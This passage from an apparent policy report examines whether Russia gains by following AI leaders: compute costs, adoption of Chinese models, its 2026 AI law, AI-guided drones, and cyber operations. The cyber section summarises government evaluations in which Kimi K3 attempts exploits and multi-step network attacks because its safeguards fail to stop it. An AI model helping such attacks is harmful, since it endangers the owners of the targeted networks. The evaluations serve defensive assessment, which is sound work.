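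The United States might become a second source of strong open-weight models, which would weaken China's position in that bargaining. The House chairmen want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt as an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek. The licences could forbid Russian or military use, but Russian developers could download the models anyway.

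## Whether a follower can put copied models to use

Russian companies can download almost any model that Chinese developers publish, and in 2026 they began using these models on a large scale. The third premise of the argument for following is that a follower can turn such models into better products, services and government. That takes skills, hardware and organisation, which downloading a model does not provide.

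### What a borrower has to know already

A follower needs the ability that the business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named in the title of their 1990 article, *Absorptive Capacity*. They defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially, and argued that it depends mostly on related knowledge the firm already has. For example, a bank that has never built software can't easily judge which model suits its records or notice when the model gets them wrong.

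On this view, research produces both new inventions and the ability to understand other people's. A firm that stops doing research because it can borrow will gradually get worse at borrowing. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that in a fast-moving field, a firm that doesn't invest early may never learn enough to see what it is missing. This suggests that a follower can't save the whole cost of research. Training GigaChat gives Sberbank a staff who can read DeepSeek's papers and use what is in them, even if the training looks wasteful when one only compares GigaChat with Qwen.

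Open-weight models partly lower this barrier. People can instruct them in ordinary Russian, and the models can write much of the software that connects them to a company's records. Running a large model efficiently or trusting it with unsupervised work still takes a lot of expertise. Russia's software industry has the basic skills. CNews (2026) reported in November that 90% of Russian companies that develop software were actively using generative AI, though companies had been slow to enter such products in the state's register of Russian software.

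### Ding's case for spreading technology widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known argument that use matters more than invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, more widely through their economies than their rivals do. Many historians instead credit early dominance of new industries. Ding thinks this spread depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant ones.

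| Period | Industries others emphasise | What spread, according to Ding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1700s to mid-1800s | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery, across many trades | Britain pulled ahead |
| 1870–1914 | Chemicals and electrical goods, where Germany was strong | Machine tools for making interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain |
| 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics and memory chips, where Japan was strong | Computers, throughout the economy | The United States stayed ahead of Japan |

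Ding has only three cases, and each has other explanations. The United States also had a larger population and more natural resources than Britain, and Japan's property and stock bubble burst in 1990. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a rich country can afford more engineers and newer machines. The biggest problem with applying the cases to followers is that the winners were at or near the frontier of the technology they spread. The cases are therefore much better evidence that a leader can waste its lead than that a country can win with technology it mostly borrows.

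Ding's theory also gives little reason to expect Russia to make good use of copied models. In a 2023 article, he described the Soviet Union after the Second World War as having a "diffusion deficit", because its science impressed foreign observers but its factories were slow to adopt new methods. Russia may still have a similar deficit. The World Intellectual Property Organization ranks it 28th for human capital and research but only 62nd for knowledge and technology outputs, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. Russia spent 0.94% of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6% in China.

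### What a free model costs to run

An organisation that downloads a model first needs enough chip memory to hold it:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

For a model with one trillion parameters, that gives:

| Precision | Memory for the weights | Fewest H100 chips | Chips in full servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (2 bytes) | 2 terabytes | 25 | 32 |
| 8 bits (1 byte) | 1 terabyte | 13 | 16 |
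| 4 bits (half a byte) | 0.5 terabytes | 7 | 8 |

The chips need spare memory, shown in the last column, to store the text of each conversation in progress. Renting 16 chips at three dollars an hour each costs about $420,000 a year, which a large company can easily afford. Russian cloud providers can already host models of nearly this size. CNews' *Миллион токенов контекста и 753 млрд параметров* (2026) describes a model with 753 billion parameters hosted by Turbo Oblako.

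Serving many people takes far more. If *N* people each use *u* tokens a day, the busiest hour is *k* times as busy as the average, and one chip produces *r* tokens a second, then

chips = (N × u × k) / (86,400 × r)

because a day has 86,400 seconds. DeepSeek has published figures that give a realistic value for *r*. On one day in early 2025, it generated 168 billion tokens on an average of about 1,800 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is a little over 1,000 tokens a second per chip, including the work of reading the users' prompts. DeepSeek achieved this by spreading the model over many chips and storing work it could reuse. The table assumes a million daily users and a peak three times the average, and compares DeepSeek's rate with that of an operator who gets 300 tokens a second from the same chip.

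| What each person does in a day | Tokens | Chips at 1,000 tokens a second | Chips at 300 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets ten ordinary answers | 10,000 | 350 | 1,160 |
| Gets ten answers with long reasoning | 50,000 | 1,740 | 5,790 |
| Has an agent do a long programming job | 1,000,000 | 34,700 | 115,700 |

The difference between the last two columns measures absorptive capacity in chips. A less skilled operator needs more than three times as many chips to do the same work, and a country under sanctions is least able to get the extra ones.

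At three dollars an hour, the ordinary answers cost about $9 per person a year and the agents more than $900. The 15,000 H100s in the more ambitious reading of Russia's 2030 target could provide ordinary answers for 43 million people but agents for only about 430,000. A shortage of chips therefore limits a follower much more as AI moves from answering questions to doing jobs.

### Russian companies turn to Chinese models

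In August 2026 the business newspaper Kommersant published figures from Russia's main cloud platforms. Customers of Yandex AI Studio, where companies pay to use various models, consumed 597 billion tokens in the first half of the year, 18 times as many as a year earlier. Yandex's own models handled 54% of these tokens, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 7.5%. MWS Cloud, part of the telecoms group MTS, reported even faster growth for Chinese models alone, from 39.1 billion tokens in all of 2025 to over 400 billion in six months, according to CNews' *Потребление китайских LLM в России выросло более чем в 11 раз* (2026).

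The Chinese share is larger than it looks, because some Russian models are built on Chinese ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). T-Bank and MTS both started from a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters. According to Yandex's documentation, starting Alice AI LLM from Qwen's weights cut the training time by an order of magnitude. Yandex has since trained a base model from scratch, but much of the 54% is probably still Chinese in origin.

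Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that the companies choose Chinese models because the models cost less and sanctions make Western services hard to pay for. The cloud company Selectel told Kommersant that open weights also let customers keep their data in Russia.

Token counts overstate this growth. According to Yandex Cloud, AI Studio's half-year token use rose 18-fold, but its monthly recurring revenue in June was only 1.8 times as high as a year earlier. Revenue per token therefore fell by about 90%, roughly in line with the worldwide fall in prices. Revenue growth of 80% in a year is still fast, but it starts from a low base. AI and information security together brought in 9% of Yandex Cloud's half-year revenue, or about 1.5 billion roubles ($18 million).

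MWS Cloud expects Russian spending on language models to reach 19.6 billion roubles ($236 million) in 2026, including almost 1.5 billion in the cloud. But Turbo Oblako estimates that cloud spending alone could be at least 10 to 12 billion roubles.

A shortage of chips doesn't seem to limit this kind of use yet. By the formula above, only about 200 well-run H100s could process all the reported tokens on Yandex AI Studio and all the Chinese-model tokens on MWS Cloud. Training and consumer chatbots need many more chips, and so would agents, which already account for about 30% of tokens on Yandex AI Studio.

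Surveys suggest that Russians have wide access to AI but use it unevenly. AK&M's *The share of large Russian companies using generative AI has exceeded 70%* (2026) reports that 71% of large companies use it in at least one business function. The figure comes from a survey of 150 technical directors by a consultancy and Yandex, which sells AI, and a company with a single chatbot would count. Among Yandex Cloud's large customers, 37% use its AI services. Outside work, one Russian in nine uses AI, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026), which draws on data from a mobile operator. Yandex's assistant reaches 67% of these users and DeepSeek 29%.

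Banks, retailers and IT companies account for 83% of consumption on Yandex Cloud. That figure includes ordinary computing as well as AI, but it suggests that Russia is still far from using AI across many industries, which Ding considers decisive.

### A law that makes room for borrowing

Russia's first AI law tries to encourage domestic models without giving up foreign ones. Putin signed it on 26 July 2026. It applies to general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters and creates two privileged categories, whose rules take effect on 1 March 2027. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions:

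| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian company under Russian control | The same |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open licence |
| Control of development | Russian developer does all stages and can repeat the training | Russian developer determines the essential characteristics |
| Where it runs and stores data | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
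| Content | Must pass a state check against Russian law and "traditional values" | The same |

The national category legalises what most Russian developers already do. A version of Qwen could qualify, depending on which characteristics the government decides are essential. The requirement for an open licence could cause trouble later, because some newer Chinese licences restrict large commercial users.

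Developers in both categories can receive state support. They may also train without permission on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are openly accessible. According to the Russian Linux community's account of the law, other developers don't get this protection, which could push them to apply for either status.

The law does not ban foreign models, but it lets the government reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expect the government to start with state information systems and possibly go further. Systems already using other models on 1 March 2027 can keep them until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia. The digital minister, Shadaev, told a conference on 26 November that he expected several sovereign models and more national ones. Asked how many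 sovereign models there would be, he said he would like "at least two", according to the news agency Prime. He expects the first candidates in the spring.

GigaChat and Yandex's new base model look like the obvious candidates for sovereign status. If ministries, schools and hospitals have to use models that are six months or more behind Qwen, the state will lose some of the benefit of following. In return, Sberbank and Yandex get customers whose payments will let Russia keep its own engineers, which Cohen and Levinthal would count as a gain. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, argues that the law will entrench these two companies' monopoly and hold the industry back. She lobbies for other IT firms, so she has an interest in the outcome, but the danger is real because a protected supplier has less reason to improve.

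### Selling "sovereign AI" abroad

The law also makes promoting Russian AI abroad a national aim. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, told Reuters that the bank was looking for customers in countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. According to the Atlantic Council's summary of the interview, he admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be affordable and easy to adapt.

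Since such a customer could download Qwen for free, Sberbank would mainly be selling absorptive capacity, in the form of engineers who can install a model, train it on local languages and laws, and keep it running. Some governments might also want help controlling a model's answers about politics. A 2025 study found that GigaChat and YandexGPT often refuse to answer sensitive questions.

The plan could work on a small scale, since many countries lack these skills. But Chinese companies can offer the same service with better models and their own chips, while Russia is short of chips. The Atlantic Council also notes that the law doesn't specify whether a foreign government gets a copy it can run and change, or only access to a service in Russia, which would make it dependent on Russia instead of another supplier.

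### Do weak courts block commercial use?

Kiselev blames Russia's lag on weak property rights and courts, and doubts that the country can profit from AI no matter how it gets the models. Kiselev quotes the historian Loren Graham, who told a Russian audience in 2016, "You want the milk without the cow." If entrepreneurs can't expect to keep the reward, inventions stay in the laboratory.

His clearest example is Iran. Sanctions kept foreign rivals out in the 2010s, and local versions of Amazon and Uber grew quickly. Members of the elite then took over these businesses, and many founders gave up. His Russian example is the social network VK, whose shares have lost more than 80% of their value in five years despite state support and little competition.

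Russia's internet companies are evidence against the broad form of this argument, since weak property rights did not stop Russians from adopting the internet. Kiselev acknowledges that the online marketplaces Avito, Wildberries and Ozon changed Russian commerce and made money. Yandex competed successfully with Google for years under the same courts. According to a ranking cited by 虎嗅网, Yandex's browser, which includes the Alice AI assistant, has 71 million monthly users, although not all of them use the assistant.

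The sale of Yandex supports a narrower version of this claim. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to local investors for 475 billion roubles, after the government required a discount of at least half the market value. The services kept working, but foreign shareholders lost a lot of money, and the founder built his next AI company abroad. The losses will probably make future investors more cautious.

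China's courts don't reliably protect a company from the Communist Party either. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and the next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Alibaba still went on to develop the Qwen models. Chinese entrepreneurs have a huge market, many private rivals to compete against, and a government that wants some of them to succeed. These advantages seem able to outweigh weak legal protection, at least for a time.

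The argument best explains who adopts AI. Large incumbents like Sberbank can add a chatbot without much fear of losing their business, while a new company that wants to replace an incumbent takes a much bigger political risk. Russian AI use does lean towards large firms, and on MWS Cloud they mostly use it to automate customer service and write marketing material. But big companies tend to adopt AI first in other countries as well, so this pattern can't show whether the argument is right.

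### How much China uses its models

China has quickly put near-frontier models into mass use. Within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district was using 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's models for tasks such as handling documents. The government-run China Internet Network Information Center counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 43% of the population.

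Comparing this with American use is difficult. Microsoft, using one method for many countries, estimated that 28.3% of working-age Americans and 16.3% of working-age Chinese used AI in the second half of 2025. Its estimates start from data on its own products, so they probably miss a lot of use on Chinese phones. The Chinese count may include people who rarely use AI. The United States could easily have been ahead then, but the two figures for China are too far apart to be sure.

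Token totals don't show whether a follower can put copied models to use. China's National Data Administration said that the country's daily use rose from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to over 30 trillion in June 2025. In July 2025 Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 32 trillion a day, so one American company was handling about as many as all of China. But Google's total covers users around the world, and many of its tokens go into search summaries that users didn't request.

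Business survey results depend just as much on definitions. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau began asking companies whether they used AI in any business function, rather than only to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. China's official penetration targets also measure how many people have the technology rather than what they gain from it.

Even so, China uses far more AI than Russia. Its total for June 2025 was about 21,000 tokens per person per day, while reported use on Russia's Yandex AI Studio and MWS Cloud in early 2026 was about 40. The Russian figure leaves out consumer chatbots, Sberbank and companies that run models on their own servers, but even if it covered only a twentieth of Russian use, China's use per person would still be more than 25 times as high. China uses AI on this enormous scale despite being several months behind the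 Americans.

### Access and gain

Earlier technologies often spread years before they raised productivity. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left the old shafts and belts in place. Productivity rose strongly in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

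A bank's support chatbot is a bit like that single large motor. It saves some staff time, but the bank still approves loans and checks documents as before. A follower gains much more when it redesigns the work, which requires people who understand both the model and the business, records that software can read, and managers willing to change how their departments operate. The mining company Nornickel may be closer to such a redesign. Yandex Cloud says Nornickel has built more than 30 AI agents for office and production tasks, but gives no figure for what they save.

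A follower that gains from AI should therefore show rising output per worker in many industries, not just rising token use. Its companies should also be free to switch to better models, which Russia's law could prevent in the public sector. On the available evidence, the third premise holds for China and for Russia's large banks, retailers and technology companies. In the rest of the Russian economy, AI adoption is still mostly a plan. In November the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said a draft programme for introducing AI across the economy was ready, RT reported.

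## Military and cyber uses of borrowed AI

The war against Ukraine gives Russia its strongest reason to turn borrowed AI into strategic advantage, because a drone unit that doesn't adapt soon loses its drones to jamming, while a factory can put off adopting AI for years. The war also gives outsiders unusually good evidence of how Russia uses borrowed AI, because Ukraine takes apart the weapons it recovers.

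### Two theories of how military technology spreads

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that money and organisation determine which countries adopt a military innovation. Cheap technology with civilian uses spreads quickly, but even countries that can afford a technology are slow to adopt it if it requires them to change how their army trains, how it is structured or which careers lead to promotion.

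Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), using the aircraft carrier as one example. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was committed to battleships, so it valued carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own.

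Horowitz described two possible outcomes for AI. If armies can use much the same algorithms as businesses, AI will spread fast, leads will be short, and the countries that reorganise best will gain the most. If the important military uses need research that only armies do, copying will be hard and the first adopter will keep its edge. He also noted that training an algorithm takes expensive hardware, but others can copy the trained software and run it on far less hardware.

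The defence researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli are more doubtful about copying. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), they argue that modern weapons have become too complex to imitate cheaply. Imperial Germany could copy British battleships before the First World War, but a modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of components, and much of the knowledge of how to build one exists only in the heads of thousands of engineers. Stolen blueprints leave most of this out. Interviewed by Gady (2019) for *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli said that China had invested more than $20 billion in aircraft engines over a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. (China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighter, so the obstacle was slow to overcome but not permanent.)

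Some analysts expected AI to give latecomers a cheap way around this problem. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, replied that complexity makes both imitation and disruption harder, especially for ships and aircraft that must survive in contested areas.

None of them was writing about downloadable weights, which are unusually easy to copy. The developer's engineers have already used their know-how to train the model, and every copy works as well as the original. The obstacle the Gillis describe therefore mostly disappears for the model itself, but it still applies when an army has to fit the model into a weapon that must work despite jamming and deception. Horowitz's obstacle also remains, since downloading a file doesn't change how an army trains its soldiers.

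The two theories also led to different expectations about drones. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said reliable drones were harder to develop than most people admitted, basic countermeasures could defeat them, and most countries lacked the communications to operate them. He underestimated how widely armies would use them. A senior officer in Russia's drone forces says drones now carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions. But Gilli was right about countermeasures such as jamming, which is a main reason for putting AI on board drones.

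### What Ukraine finds inside Russian drones

Bondar's CSIS report on Russian drones is the most detailed public study of how Russia uses AI in combat. She worked from Russian official documents, leaders' statements and more than 150 Telegram channels, some closed, where engineers and volunteers discuss their work. She then interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists to check her findings against what happens at the front.

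To find out where the hardware comes from, CSIS used a public database in which Ukrainian military intelligence lists foreign parts from Russian weapons. It had more than 5,350 entries in January 2026. CSIS selected the 705 drone components that could support AI and sorted them by the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters:

| Component | Number | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | United States 57%, Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands 8% |
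| Memory | 122 | United States 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | United States 38%, China 16%, Japan 15% |

Overall, American companies make about 56% of the components and Chinese companies less than 9%. These shares are based on who makes the components, not who supplies them to Russia. CSIS also reports that China has become the main route for restricted chips into Russia, as direct exports from Western countries have fallen sharply. The Chinese government therefore has more influence over Russia's drone production than the table suggests, and the US government has less.

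The processor category is also broad, because CSIS included every processor that could in theory run AI. Switzerland's large share probably consists mostly of cheap microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics, which are common in flight controls and can run only very small neural networks. The database also comes from an agency that wants Western governments to enforce sanctions more strictly.

Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and cameras, are better evidence of AI on board Russian drones. Ukraine has recovered them from at least three types. The modules are far weaker than data-centre chips, but they are cheap, widely sold for civilian purposes and hard to control, so Russia's shortage of large AI chips has not kept AI off its drones.

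### From volunteer workshops to mass production

The Molniya, a simple fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, is the drone that best fits Horowitz's theory. Volunteer engineers built the first ones in garages, outside the official arms industry, and reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. After it had proved itself, the government paid to expand production and put a company in charge of mass-producing it. All versions now in mass production have basic AI that can keep the drone on target if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

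The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, and a version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, an older and more sophisticated Russian attack drone, costs about $50,000. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, that month's Molniyas would have cost about $11 million, compared with about $20 million for the Lancets.

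Kronshtadt fits the Gillis' theory better. It makes large, complex drones, mainly for the state, and promised groups of drones that would coordinate their own attacks. CSIS found no evidence that these ever worked in combat. Ukraine has repeatedly shot down the company's main drone, the Orion, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Both theories therefore hold in Russia, which quickly mass-produced a drone built from simple materials and commercial electronics but has struggled with the kind of complex aircraft the Gillis had in mind.

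Bondar considers training at least as important as hardware. Volunteers opened drone schools in about 20 Russian cities and changed their courses as fast as tactics changed, while the regular army was slow to adapt. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a drone unit whose members both fight and teach, partly on the volunteers' model. The ministry then created a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. Horowitz thinks armies find this kind of reorganisation hardest, but Russia managed it during a war. The results are uneven, as some contract soldiers still reach the front after only three weeks of training.

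### A five-year-old model on a new drone

The V2U is the most autonomous Russian drone that CSIS describes. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no equipment to communicate with an operator, so there was no signal to jam. The drone navigates on its own and uses a neural network to search for and select targets. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and that it has kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties.

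The hardware supports her conclusion for the later drones, since a drone with no radio can't receive commands. The evidence for more advanced group behaviour is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. But V2Us recovered in June and July still had mobile-phone modems, so a human operator may have redirected the group.

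The V2U's neural network is YOLOv5, which finds objects in pictures. The company Ultralytics published it in 2020, about five years before Ukraine began recovering these drones. Its largest standard version has about 87 million weights, while the largest Chinese open-weight models have more than two trillion. Businesses use YOLO models for jobs like counting cars or checking products on a conveyor belt.

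A drone needs a small model because it has to process each camera image within a fraction of a second, on a chip powered by the drone's battery. It can't send the images to a data centre when the enemy is jamming its communications. The model's performance depends more on being trained with pictures of the right vehicles, in the right weather and from the right height, than on its size. Russia has been collecting these pictures systematically since 2025, when Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a database of the losses that drones inflict. The army links each operator's footage to a personal number, which makes results harder to falsify, and uses the footage to train its AI.

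Russia borrowed both the V2U drone's neural network and its main processor, so the drone is a good example of gaining from others' technology. But Russia didn't need to follow the frontier to build it, because it could have used the same model even if American and Chinese developers had stopped publishing in 2021.

### Language models in headquarters

Frontier language models could matter more for planning operations, analysing intelligence and handling paperwork. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, also by Bondar, reports a Russian analysis in which commanders spent more than 55% of their time on documents when planning and carrying out missions. Good language models are well suited to summarising reports and drafting orders.

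Russian military researchers consider text their weakest area of AI. They rate the readiness of their technology from 1 (only the basic principles are known) to 9 (the system has been proven in use). AI for images and sound scores 6 to 9, and AI for text scores 1 to 3. When the report came out in February 2026, the Russian armed forces had no certified AI system for text in operational use.

Both CSIS reports state in their summaries that Russians adapt foreign open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen for military use, and the drone report adds DeepSeek. The evidence in the body of the reports is much weaker. The drone report's four case studies are all about drones, and neither report describes a language model in use at a particular Russian headquarters or ministry. The report on command bases its forecast largely on civilian job advertisements. More than a third of Russian AI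 vacancies mentioned systems that let a language model search an organisation's own documents, and start-ups preferred foreign open-weight models for such work. Bondar infers from this that the army will "likely" use the same tools.

It is reasonable to infer that Russian defence organisations use foreign open-weight models, since these let them keep their data on their own machines. T-Bank publicly released its version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in late 2024, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. A military contractor could therefore download a model that a Russian bank had already adapted. Individual officers and engineers probably use such models informally too. But in November 2025 Putin said that defence, the security services and public administration must rely only on AI developed in Russia. If the army follows that order strictly,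 it will have to use weaker models.

The low ratings for text also suggest weak absorptive capacity. By 2025 anyone could download a model that writes good Russian, so the army's problem can't have been a lack of models. It still had to test and certify them, run them on secure computers and give them access to records that different organisations hold in different formats. CSIS describes military research institutes that still use paper questionnaires to find out what a new system should do.

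The largest improvement described in the report on command came from much simpler software called Glaz/Groza, which unknown developers made for the Russian army. It passes a target's position from a drone operator to an artillery crew and calculates how to aim. Bondar writes that it cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. Its main functions are maps, messages and ballistic tables, none of which needs a neural network.

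Most of Russia's measurable military gain comes from cheap electronics, ordinary software, better training and small vision models. Frontier models may have helped indirectly, since Russian programmers widely use AI to write code, but nobody has measured how much this speeds up military software development. The American Maven system, which used Claude to help planners select targets in Iran, suggests that a strong language model can substantially help headquarters staff. There is no public evidence that Russia has a comparable system.

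### Chinese military use of open-weight models

Evidence of military experiments with language models is more direct in China. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on 100,000 military dialogues to create a model called ChatBIT. The researchers wrote that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether the army used it.

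A year later, Chinese military researchers had largely switched to Chinese models. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. The state arms company Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. The comparison doesn't show that the system's assessments were right.

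Tenders and demonstrations show what the Chinese army wants and how quickly military researchers can move from a foreign model to a domestic one once a good one exists. They don't prove that the army's units rely on these systems. China can now follow months behind the United States without depending on American models. Russia can't yet do the same, because its own models are further behind.

### Ukraine has the same tools

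A follower gains a strategic advantage only if it gets more from AI than its opponent does. Ukraine has access to the same vision models, small Nvidia computers and Chinese language models as Russia. In December 2025 it also chose Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, as the basis for a national language model.

Ukraine was ahead of Russia in software for managing drones when the two sides were last compared. Its Delta system puts information from drones and other sources on one map and includes tools for controlling drones. According to CSIS, Russian military scholars wrote in early 2025 that their army had no full equivalent and was 1.5 to 2 years behind. The scholars may have wanted a larger budget, but they had little other reason to make their own side look bad. In August 2025 Belousov announced Svod, a system meant to close part of this gap. An earlier Russian system with similar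 aims had reached production by 2018 but performed badly in the field.

The US Army's Transformation and Training Command, T2COM (2025), called Russia's use of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient". Bondar is more impressed, partly because she gives more weight to how fast Russia expands production once something works. Her reports describe Ukraine as more inventive and Russia as quick to copy and scale up. In a sense this is a follower strategy, with Russia following Ukraine rather than the AI developers in California or Beijing.

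In a long war, a larger country can benefit more from a cheap design that both sides know how to make. But AI guidance has also raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes, so each side's gain partly offsets the other's. Borrowed AI has probably kept Russia from falling further behind, but none of the evidence shows that it has given Russia an overall advantage over Ukraine.

### Why a lag costs more in cyber operations

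Cyber operations depend much more directly on frontier models. A language model can search software for flaws and write programs that exploit them, and the best models are now far better at this than slightly older ones. Russian state hackers have used a Chinese open-weight model in at least one operation.

The best public comparison of Kimi K3 with the leading American models is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which British and American government testers published in July. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks use known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models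 reached step 28.5.

K3 was still a clear advance on GLM-5.2, the strongest Chinese open-weight model of the previous month, which scored 24.4% and reached step 11. Both sides have released stronger models since then, so the gap may have changed.

UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. The American models ran without their usual safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal without special access might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. The comparison without safeguards is more useful for assessing a contest between states, because American agencies may be able to get versions of the American models without safeguards.

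A small difference in ability grows over a long attack, because one failure can stop everything that follows. Suppose a model completes each step with probability *p* and has to complete all 32. Its chance of finishing is

P = p³²

K3 finished the simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, which implies a success rate of about 93% per step. The strongest American models finished six or seven times out of ten, which implies about 99% per step. A difference of six percentage points per step therefore produces a more than sixfold difference in finished attacks. This calculation is simplified, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake. It predicts that K3 would reach step 12 on average, but K3 reached step 17, probably because the harder steps come late.

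Recognising a vehicle from a drone is closer to a single step. If an older model recognises 80% of vehicles and a newer one recognises 90%, the side with the older model needs one eighth more drones to recognise as many vehicles. A large army can afford the extra drones when each costs a few hundred or even a few thousand dollars.

Extra attempts are less useful against a computer network. On the test, K3 could make up much of the difference by trying again, since ten attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. Real defenders who notice a failed attack can block the next one. Repetition also doesn't help with tasks the model can't do. K3 never gained full control of the target in any ExploitBench task, while the leading American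 models did so in about half of them.

Cyber targets also change faster than physical ones. A tank looks much the same from year to year, although crews can camouflage it, so a recognition model from 2020 can still be useful. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once the developer has fixed it and users have installed the update. Defenders with a frontier model can search their own software months before a follower has an equally capable model, and fix many of the flaws that the follower's model would have found. Anthropic gave this head start for defenders as a reason for holding back Claude Mythos in April 2026.

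Many organisations take months to install updates, so an older model is still somewhat useful for attacking them. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if it starts with access. This could let Russia attack poorly protected businesses or local authorities more often at little extra cost. Well-defended military and government networks are worth much more to an intelligence service, but using a model even a few months behind the leaders could matter a great deal when attacking them.

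Russia's experienced hackers could partly compensate for a borrowed model's weaknesses by doing the work it can't. The British and American testers measured only models working alone, so their results don't show how capable hackers would be with a borrowed model. American defenders can combine skilled people with stronger models, and so can Ukrainian defenders where American companies give them access.

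## When a lag of months matters

The fourth premise of the argument for following is that a lag of months does not decide who gains power. Russia's experience so far is mixed. A vision model published in 2020 still picks out targets for new Russian drones, while a language model a few months behind the leaders fails at cyber attacks that the leading models can complete. How much a lag matters depends on what a country uses AI for and whether the leader keeps advancing at the same speed.

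### Thresholds and contests

Some uses have a threshold, a level of ability above which a better model adds little. Once a model transcribes court hearings accurately enough for a clerk to sign the record, the court gains almost nothing from a newer one. A country that gets such a model eight months late loses eight months of benefit, or about 7% of the total if courts use the technology for ten years. Much of what Russian banks and retailers do with Qwen probably has a threshold of this kind.

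In other uses, only ability relative to an opponent counts. Clancy and Naugle give the example of fighter aircraft, which analysts sort into generations. They expect a fleet of mostly fifth-generation jets to do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones, although the older jets fly as well as ever. The bigger the gap between generations, the more lopsided the fight, so a side that is only slightly behind may be able to compensate with numbers. The closest equivalent in AI is the search for unknown software flaws, because the side that finds a flaw first can fix it or exploit it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones in this field.

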